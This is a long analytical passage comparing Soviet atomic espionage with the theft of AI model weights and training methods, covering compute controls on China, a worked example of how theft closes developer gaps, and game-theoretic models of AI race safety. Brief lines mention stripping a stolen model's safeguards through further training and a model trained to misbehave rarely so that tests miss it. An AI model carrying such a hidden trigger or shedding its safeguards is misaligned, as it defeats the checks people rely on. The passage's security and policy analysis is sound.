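The 1946 Act harmed Britain more than it harmed the Soviet Union. British scientists had helped start the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the two leaders kept the agreement secret from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. The new law forbade the commission to share restricted data with any foreign country, including Britain. McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed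 the law in that form if it had known about the wartime promises.

May's arrest can't have helped Britain's case, since he was a British scientist. But Truman was already backing away in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the Act, when he refused a request from Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, for help building atomic plants. Secrecy within the American government probably hurt Britain's case more than the Soviet spies did, because it left Congress to write the law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

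On 8 January 1947 Attlee and a few other ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. They were reacting to the American refusal to share nuclear information, but they also feared that the United States would retreat into isolation, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would no longer count as a great power. Parliament learned of the decision in May 1948. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design team, and on 3 October 1952 Britain tested a plutonium implosion bomb off the coast of Australia.

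Penney's team drew on what British scientists, including Fuchs, had learned at Los Alamos. While Fuchs ran theoretical physics at Harwell, he helped Penney's designers with their calculations. He thus passed knowledge of implosion to Britain legally and to the Soviet Union as a spy, and both countries tested a plutonium bomb based on the American design.

Britain would probably have built a bomb even without the McMahon Act. Attlee's government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, when McMahon's bill still contained no secrecy rules, and Britain's wish to remain a great power did not depend on American law. The Act delayed the British bomb, raised its cost, and made a shared programme much harder to arrange.

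Britain and the United States discussed such a programme in 1949. Britain would have left most production to the United States, sent some of its best weapons scientists there and received a number of American-made bombs. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) cites MI5's official historian, who judged that the case led to "a crisis in the Special Relationship".

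The arrest is the one event through which a spy may have affected the number of nuclear powers, but its effect is doubtful. Louis Johnson and some leading members of Congress had already opposed the scheme, and the British were reluctant to give up their own production. If the talks had succeeded, Britain would still have had bombs in the early 1950s, though perhaps American ones, and would have kept the people and most of the knowledge needed to make more. The United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and when the Act was withholding little that the British did not already have.

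### France and China

The next two nuclear powers owed little to spies.

| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First test | Most important outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | Stolen American design; uranium from occupied Europe |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | Wartime work at Los Alamos |
| France | In steps, 1954 to 1958 | February 1960 | Wartime work in Canada and Chicago |
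| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | Soviet plants, training and advice |

French scientists were among the leaders in fission research in 1939, and several of them spent the war in the Anglo-Canadian project. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt learned to handle plutonium in Seaborg's laboratory in Chicago and used that experience to extract the first French plutonium in 1949. The programme then moved slowly because French governments could not agree whether they wanted a bomb. Defeat in Indochina in 1954 and the prospect of German rearmament helped to settle the argument in favour of a bomb, as did the humiliation at Suez in 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. American secrecy delayed the French and gave them another reason to rely on themselves.

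China started with far less industry, but its Soviet ally willingly gave it the kind of help that spies had once stolen. In October 1957 the Soviet government promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical documents. It never delivered the bomb, but Soviet engineers helped design and equip a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, and in 1958 Soviet weapons designers went to Beijing and described an implosion bomb. As the alliance broke down, Nikita Khrushchev cancelled the sample in 1959 and withdrew Soviet specialists in 1960. Chinese engineers finished the plant themselves, and it produced the uranium for the 1964 test.

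A little of what Fuchs and Hall stole probably reached China through the Soviet Union. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman have also claimed that Fuchs briefed a Chinese physicist after he moved to East Germany in 1959. The evidence for this is thin, and China already had Soviet advice on the same subject. The most important Soviet aid was the enrichment plant, which espionage could not have supplied.

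Delaying the 1949 Soviet test by one or two years would not have changed Soviet nuclear aid to China in 1957. The spies are more likely to have affected China through the Korean War, when American leaders talked openly about atomic weapons and gave Mao a strong reason to want his own. If an earlier Soviet bomb made that war slightly more likely, it also slightly raised the chance of an early Chinese bomb. But Mao's quarrel with the United States over Taiwan would have given him much the same reason a few years later.

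### Scientists under suspicion

Each exposure made life harder for innocent scientists. In Britain, the search for disloyal scientists began after May's conviction, when MI5, the security service, re-examined its files on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or on the far left. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections. MI5 also watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers.

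Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the bomb project and given him a room in his house, came under suspicion more than once. MI5 opened his letters from January to May 1947 and tapped his telephone in 1949, when he and Fuchs were the main suspects in the search for the spy mentioned in decrypted cables. Kassimeris and Price found that MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several more scientists on the day Fuchs's arrest became public. When Peierls telephoned his wife, Genia, about the arrest, MI5 heard her ask whether he was in the same danger. She wrote to Fuchs in prison that people would suspect his colleagues for years to come. Fuchs also expected his actions to "do much harm to scientists here and in America".

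Peierls kept his professorship but gave up consulting at Harwell in 1957 after American officials objected to his access to secret papers. Kassimeris and Price stress that Britain had no general witch-hunt. However, the government introduced much more intrusive background checks for atomic work, partly to reassure Washington.

The United States went further. In March 1948 a congressional committee called Edward Condon, the physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, one of the weakest links in atomic security. The Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, for publishing an open letter to Stalin. In 1950 the FBI began investigating Albert Einstein, and its file on him eventually grew to more than 1,500 pages. Senator Joseph McCarthy made his first famous speech about communists in government a week after Fuchs's arrest.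 Amy Knight, a historian of the Gouzenko case, writes that the accusers stopped distinguishing between sympathy for communism and spying for Stalin (quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War*).

Suspicion of communists had some basis, since most of the atomic spies had been communists. But so few communists were spies that a search based on political opinions was bound to catch mostly innocent people. It could also drive away people the country needed.

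Qian Xuesen was one of the best rocket scientists in the United States. Born in China, he had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In June 1950, four months after Fuchs's arrest, the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had been a member of the Communist Party. Qian denied it, and nobody ever proved that he was a spy. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him. They kept him in the country for five years so that any secrets he knew would go out of date, and deported him in 1955 while negotiating with China over American prisoners.

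Within months Qian was organising the Chinese missile programme, which he led for many years. In October 1966 one of its missiles carried a live atomic warhead across western China and exploded it over a test site. China would have acquired both nuclear weapons and missiles without him, since the Soviet Union had supplied missiles to copy. He probably helped China build better missiles sooner, and he helped train a generation of its engineers.

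## How much could theft speed up a rival AI developer?

Soviet spies could copy the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union had to produce the plutonium itself. Some things at a leading AI company today would also be hard to copy, but the finished product is a file, so a thief could copy it along with the design.

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question or instruction into a response. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model. During training, specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights step by step. Developers also need chips to run the finished model for users. People in the field call chips, and the time to use them, compute. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper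 or the model better.

### The parts compared

| Atomic project | AI development | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Implosion design | Algorithmic secrets | Copy documents and code, or hire people who know them |
| Uranium and plutonium | Compute | Make, buy, rent or smuggle chips |
| Engineers who can run reactors | Staff who can manage large training runs | Train them or hire them |
| No close counterpart | Model weights | Copy a file |

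Algorithmic secrets are the closest AI equivalent to the implosion design. Researchers may need many failed experiments to find a good method, but an insider can often explain it in one conversation. The listener also learns which approaches to ignore, as Kurchatov did.

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. It is physical and very expensive, it comes from a few suppliers, and governments try to keep it from their rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the Manhattan Project's cost of less than $50 billion (presumably in today's money) with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres.

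Governments may find chips easier to control than uranium. Groves gained control of nearly all the known uranium, but prospectors soon found more. Advanced chips have to be made with special machines, which the United States keeps China from buying. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) predicts that China probably won't produce such machines itself until after 2030. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a company can rent them in another country over the internet.

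Model weights have no real counterpart in the atomic case. Stealing a complete Nagasaki bomb would have given Stalin only one bomb, but a thief who steals a model's weights can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. The thief can also test the model the same day by giving it difficult problems, whereas Kurchatov's scientists spent years checking what the spies had sent. Such tests would quickly expose a worthless fake, though perhaps not a model trained to misbehave on rare occasions.

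*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Many of them stress that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes very fast. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because people can learn from the points where it fails. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that the atomic bomb is a single case. It can suggest which parts of an AI project are worth stealing, but the one or two years that spies saved Stalin are no guide to how much time an AI thief would save.

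### What can a thief do with stolen weights?

With enough chips, a thief can use a stolen model for almost anything its makers use it for. The thief can also adapt it to new tasks or remove its safeguards against misuse through further training, which takes far less compute than building the model did, and can use the model to generate training data for other models.

But the weights do not show how the makers produced them. To build the next model, the thief needs training methods and data, tens of thousands of chips, and staff who can keep a training run of that size going. If the thief has only the weights, the stolen model will become outdated.

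Running the model can also cost a great deal. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves the answer but uses more compute each time. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines that developers hold training compute constant while the compute for running a model grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls by a factor of about four each year for a model of a given quality. After two years the theft would be worth about a sixteenth as much, and the thief would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model on a commercial scale.

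High demand for the Chinese developer Moonshot's own model, Kimi K3, nearly left the company without enough servers after the model's launch in 2026. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity. A company that had stolen an equally popular model would have needed just as many servers. A spy agency that wanted the model for a few hundred hackers would need far fewer, so a chip shortage gives much less protection against that use.

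### Ideas or scale?

Stolen methods help a rival most if progress in AI depends on a few ideas that, like implosion, are hard to find and easy to explain. Some researchers instead hold the scaling hypothesis, which says that developers can reach far more powerful AI with roughly the techniques they already have, provided they use enough compute and data. If that is right, AI has no secret as important as implosion, and a rival that steals methods but is short of chips will stay behind.

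A large training run involves many small decisions, and bad ones can waste months. The atomic spies passed on documents about machinery and processes as well as principles, and a modern thief can copy far more in minutes than they did in years. But experienced researchers also have a sense of which experiments are worth trying that they cannot fully write down, so a rival has to hire them or wait for its own staff to learn.

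The choice between ideas and scale is also less sharp than it sounds, because better methods let a developer get more out of the same chips. Researchers often combine the two in a single measure:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods

Even a perfect bomb design was no use to the Soviet Union until the plutonium was ready. By contrast, an AI developer with a tenth of the usual number of chips can still train a weaker model. If it steals a method that makes training three times as efficient, it gains about as much as it would from tripling its chips. Stolen methods can therefore help even a rival that mainly lacks compute, although some improvements help only in very large training runs.

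### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how theft can close a gap and how the gap then reopens. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold each year, with more chips and better methods each multiplying it by about 3.2.

A rival has a tenth of the leader's chips but puts a larger share of them into its best model, so it trains that model with 3.2 times less compute than the leader uses. Its methods are a year out of date, which costs it another factor of 3.2. Its best model therefore has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. As that is one year's growth, the rival is 12 months behind. In general:

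gap in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's effective compute ÷ rival's effective compute)

Without theft, the rival's chips and methods improve as fast as the leader's, so the gap stays at 12 months. Both companies need three months to train a model. The table shows the gap in months between their best models.

| What the rival steals | At once | After 3 months | After 6 | After 9 | After 12 | After 15 |
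|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weights, once | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Methods, once | 12 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Weights, every 6 months | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Methods, continuously | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the rival steals the weights once, it catches up immediately and then falls behind as fast as the leader advances. After 12 months its own researchers produce a model as good as the stolen one, as they would have without the theft, so the theft no longer makes any difference.

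If the rival steals only the methods, it gains nothing until it has trained a model with them. The gap then falls to six months, but no further, because the rival still has fewer chips. The gap widens again as the stolen methods go out of date. However, if the rival's researchers can improve on those methods as fast as the leader's do, the gap stays at six months for good. Soviet designers similarly improved on the American bomb within about two years of testing their copy.

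Stealing both at once works little better than stealing the weights alone, because the two savings overlap, as those from Fuchs and Hall did. Repeated theft helps much more. A rival that copies the leader's weights every six months is at most six months behind, and three months behind on average, even with a tenth of the leader's chips.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much stricter security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He was at first more worried about the theft of methods than of model weights. American developers were then working on the methods for the next generation of models, and he estimated that these methods could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he thought American export controls raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps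 threefold.

He also expected developers to run out of useful text for training, a limit he called the data wall. He thought China would be stuck there unless it stole the solution from the Americans, and he warned that poor security would let it do so within 12 to 24 months.

Stolen weights would matter more as models became more capable. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just before its owner used it to speed up progress. China could then use the model in the same way, and "any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote.

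He wanted developers to cut their data centres off from outside networks, vet and monitor their staff, and have researchers work in rooms built for handling secret material, all with the government's help. He accepted that this would slow research, but thought it better to work at 90 percent of full speed and keep the results than to have everything stolen. A single company might not accept the delay because its competitors would overtake it, so he thought all developers would have to adopt these measures.

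Aschenbrenner thought that such security could work because only dozens of people at each company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. But a similar need-to-know rule at Los Alamos did not stop Fuchs. Hatz cites earlier work by Ord, who concluded from the case of the atomic spies that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos.

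Chinese developers have since got past the data wall. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a model trained to reason by trial and error, but didn't explain exactly how it had done this. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model and published its method. By September 2026 China was at the frontier of model development, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

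This fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would stay competitive, but does not show that theft was the reason. Some theft has happened, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets. Chinese researchers have also developed and published good methods of their own. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, just as historians cannot tell exactly how long Khariton's designers would have needed without Fuchs. But Aschenbrenner's claim that China would be stuck without American secrets now looks too strong.

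### If the stolen model can do AI research

Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen AI model can help with further research by writing code, suggesting experiments and analysing the results. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, notes that leading developers have used AI for years in tasks such as writing code. It judges that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close.

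Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose a new model doubles the pace at which researchers improve their methods, so that efficiency rises tenfold in a year instead of 3.2-fold. If only the leader has this model, its advantage in effective compute grows from 10 times to 32 times within a year. If the rival steals the model and gets the same benefit from it, the advantage stays at 10 times, and the rival's own models would still be behind.

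The rival would probably benefit less than the leader, because it has fewer chips for running copies of the model and testing the ideas those copies produce. The leader would also soon be using a better model. Aschenbrenner's fear that the lead would vanish is more realistic if a few good ideas matter more than large experiments, or if the leader slows down and the rival does not.

According to Rhodium Group, people disagree about whether AI that builds better AI would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A single theft at the right moment could matter more than years of ordinary spying if the lead would be decisive, but if the effects are gradual, compute will continue to limit what a thief can do.

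### China's shortage of chips

Aschenbrenner thought China might build more data centres than the United States because it could supply the electricity more easily. So far, China has been shorter of chips than of power. Everlyn and colleagues count 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as many. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States has about six times as much AI compute as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

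Huawei, the biggest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as its American competitor Nvidia. Its main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye estimate Huawei's total compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and expect the company to remain about four years behind until 2030.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the compute at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the site has as much compute as about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus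 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The true figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the highest would be far below the million or more at Colossus 2.

Chinese developers make up for some of this shortage with foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese AI companies get about 24 percent of their available compute from Nvidia chips they rent in other countries and another 22 percent from smuggled chips (Jeong 2026, *46% of China's AI Compute Depends on Nvidia Chips*, a Korean news report). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute at the time, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

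Huawei also obtained chips by deception, using another Chinese company to order about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these provided as much compute as a million H100s. Like the uranium that the Soviet Union took from Germany, such chips supply the scarce material itself. A developer that already has good methods may gain more from them than from stolen secrets.

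The United States is now trying to cut off this supply. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres abroad to get a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Based on the Institute for Progress's estimates, the American advantage would rise from six times to about eleven times if China lost all its rented and smuggled chips. Rhodium Group expects an advantage of about twelve times in 2027 if the government enforces its controls strictly and also stops licensed sales of an older Nvidia chip. The rival in the worked example, with a tenth of the leader's chips, is therefore in a similar position to the one China might face under strict enforcement.

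The gap could change a lot by 2030, with Rhodium Group's scenarios ranging from threefold to seventeenfold depending on American policy and how many chips China can make. One obstacle is that AI chips need a special fast kind of memory that China can produce only in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

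Software holds Chinese AI developers back, as well as a shortage of chips. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that China is short of advanced compute while some of its less powerful chips stand idle, partly because the software does not work well with them. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and buggy, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Stolen methods written for Nvidia chips would therefore need some adapting to work on Huawei's, much as Soviet engineers had to build an American bomb design from their own materials.

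### When would theft add a frontier developer?

A frontier developer is an organisation that can build models at or near the state of the art. China already has several, including Moonshot and Z.ai, so theft by China would mainly bring existing developers closer to the leaders. Similarly, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb even without spies.

Theft could create a new frontier developer if the thief already had everything except the methods. Pakistan was in roughly this position before Khan brought back the centrifuge designs. The AI equivalent would be a government or company that had a very large data centre and competent engineers but had never trained a leading model. Stolen methods might bring it to the frontier within months. To stay there, it would have to learn to develop new methods itself or keep stealing them.

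A group with stolen weights but few chips could do serious harm with the model, but it could not build the next one and so would not become a frontier developer. Theft also offers newcomers less than it once would have, because they can download the weights of good models released by Chinese companies. A newcomer would gain only the difference between the best secret model and the best free one.

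This could change if models learn to do most AI research. A stolen model could then replace the skilled staff a newcomer lacks, and the newcomer would mainly still need compute. Everlyn and colleagues count about 15 gigawatts of data centres in the Asia-Pacific region outside China and 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of these data centres do not hold advanced AI chips, and American companies run many of them, but a few governments could probably gather enough chips to try to compete.

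Theft could also keep an existing developer from dropping out. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign compute, and Z.ai is already having trouble developing its next model, according to Jeong. If a company lost half its compute, a stolen method that doubled training efficiency could let it train as much as before, though it would still have fewer chips for running its models.

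## Would preventing theft make an AI race safer?

When a rival steals a company's model weights or methods, the company's lead shrinks, sometimes to nothing. Many people who want stronger security think this makes a disaster more likely. They argue that a developer needs a large lead to be able to stop and fix a dangerous model, because a close rival forces it to hurry. This argument assumes that close races are more dangerous than uneven ones and that leaders use their leads to improve safety, and either assumption may be wrong.

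### A model in which small leads are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

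A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the next team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the team, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken:

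leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead is 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, which makes the average lead among n teams μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is less than e, the average chance of disaster is:

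1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1))

For two teams with μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the average lead is 0.2, the leader's average safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. A third team would raise it to 81 percent. These figures are high because a team can gain more by dropping all its precautions than it could ever gain from superior skill. The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated with the longer formulas that apply to higher values of μ.

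| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity and a higher μ reduce the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

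Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about their own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race, so they stay fairly careful. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and teams that know they are almost level have a reason to take fewer precautions than their rivals. But full information is not always the most dangerous case. For two teams with μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if both know both teams' capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own.

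### Why a close race can be safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a different answer by modeling the race over time. Two states learn about a technology in steps that come at random times. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

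A state that is behind has only a primitive version of the technology, which it does not understand well. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, deploying this version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If the state catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent. A state that badly wants to win may therefore gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up. They compare this to a foot race, in which runners who are side by side have little need to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be tempted to take a short cut.

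This result depends on strong enmity and on a primitive version of the technology good enough to give a state a real chance of winning. If either is missing, the state that is behind prefers to wait, but catching up gives it a reason to deploy. A close race is then more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model. If enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

The two models differ mainly in what a team gains by catching up. In Armstrong's model, it gains only a better chance of winning, and the leader responds by taking fewer precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it also gains understanding, so it can get the same power at less risk, and it has a fair chance of mastering the technology first if it waits. Armstrong's leader can choose its safety level so that nobody overtakes it, but in the later model, chance allows even a state that is behind to win by deploying early.

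Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of Armstrong's assumptions but added luck. The team with the higher score probably wins, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how probable this is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

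Greater decisiveness (m) usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. In the main example, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is above that. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover a narrow gap cut corners. When m is low, luck has more influence on who wins, so cutting corners is less rewarding and the benefit of discovering a wide gap matters more.

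In another version, the loser can also cause a disaster, as it could if both states carried out dangerous tests. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own precautions only partly protect it. For example, if neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each state takes only 55 percent of the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered. This version probably fits AI better than the original, because several companies run powerful models at the same time and any of them could have an accident.

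### What theft would change

Theft by a rival shortens the leader's lead, can reveal to the thief how far ahead the leader is, and makes the two sides more hostile if the leader finds out. Of these effects, the shorter lead and the added hostility clearly increase the danger in Armstrong's model. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 faces a 20 percent chance of disaster. If theft cuts the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 40 percent. If a spy scandal then raises enmity to 0.6, the chance rises to 50 percent.

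The atomic case offers some support for the idea that spying fuels a race by spreading knowledge. Fuchs's report on the hydrogen bomb prompted Soviet research even though the design in it was useless. The exposure of spies also added a little to the distrust in Washington.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of theft on risk-taking depends on which state steals. A state that was already able to gamble might take fewer risks after catching up, while one that had been too far behind to try might become able to gamble for the first time. Stafford and colleagues also expect that if no state could keep secrets, a state with a temporary advantage would take more risks to use it before it disappeared.

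However, the calming effect comes from understanding the technology, and stolen model weights give a thief little understanding. The thief cannot learn from them which faults the developers found or which safeguards they tried and rejected, so it is worse off than a rival that caught up through its own research. Stolen methods and internal reports would teach a thief more, as the stolen bomb design taught Soviet physicists once they had reworked it. The argument that theft might make a race safer is therefore weakest for model weights, which are probably what a thief would most want.

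All three models also leave out much of what rivals can do. A state that is behind might sabotage its opponent's data centres, or even start a war, instead of cutting corners on its own project. Some Americans wanted to attack Soviet atomic plants while the United States still had its monopoly, and a weaker power might want to attack a leader to keep it from gaining one. Good security could make such an attack more tempting if it gave the leader a very long lead.

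### Can a leader slow down if it cannot see its rivals?

A lead can make a developer more careful only if the developer knows it is ahead. If security were so good that no project could see another's progress, a prudent leader might assume its rivals were at least level with it and not dare to slow down. On this view, developers could rush as much without spying as they would in a close race.

One answer is that an AI company can hide how it trained a model while still letting everyone see what the model can do. Its rivals then know roughly where they stand, but that information doesn't help them catch up. During the war, by contrast, the United States hid both the techniques for making a bomb and the existence of the project.

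The objection has some historical support. The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Germany was ahead. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles and the US Air Force believed that he would soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

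But leaders who know little about a rival do not always assume the worst. During their nuclear monopoly, the Americans knew very little about the Soviet project, and most overestimated their lead. Their ignorance made them relax, but it also made the Soviet test a greater shock. Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. South Africa had secretly built six atomic bombs by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think its secrecy is one reason no rival raced to match it.

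Progress in AI is easier to see than progress on a bomb. Anyone can test a released model, and analysts can roughly estimate a data centre's compute from outside. A company's best unreleased models are harder to judge, and the company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

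Making progress visible would help most when one company is far ahead, but it would not help every race. If two companies learn that they are almost level and expect the faster one to win, the models predict that both will cut corners on safety.

### What the United States did with its lead

The clearest early test of American caution came before the US monopoly began. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Further calculations made this seem extremely unlikely, but according to Stafford and colleagues some worry remained until the bomb test in New Mexico in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered, and the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival. Despite this lead, the project went ahead without a pause, because the war with Japan continued and Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam.

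After the war the Americans moved more slowly on both atomic bombs and the hydrogen bomb. Truman's government proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. In the summer of 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman refused to let the armed forces take custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

Some of this caution disappeared along with the lead. Truman sped up work on the hydrogen bomb and, during the Korean War, gave the Air Force some atomic bombs. Stafford and colleagues note that President Eisenhower later authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even though he feared that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war.

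These events fit the claim that a lead reduces the pressure to take risks. They give less support to the stronger claim that a leader uses the extra time to make its technology safer. Trouble with reactors and with the hydrogen bomb's design explains much of the slow pace. The United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, which prevent firing without a code, only in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own.

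### What AI developers do with their leads

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. By delaying to improve security, Anthropic gave up some of its lead to protect the rest from theft.

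*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop better ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

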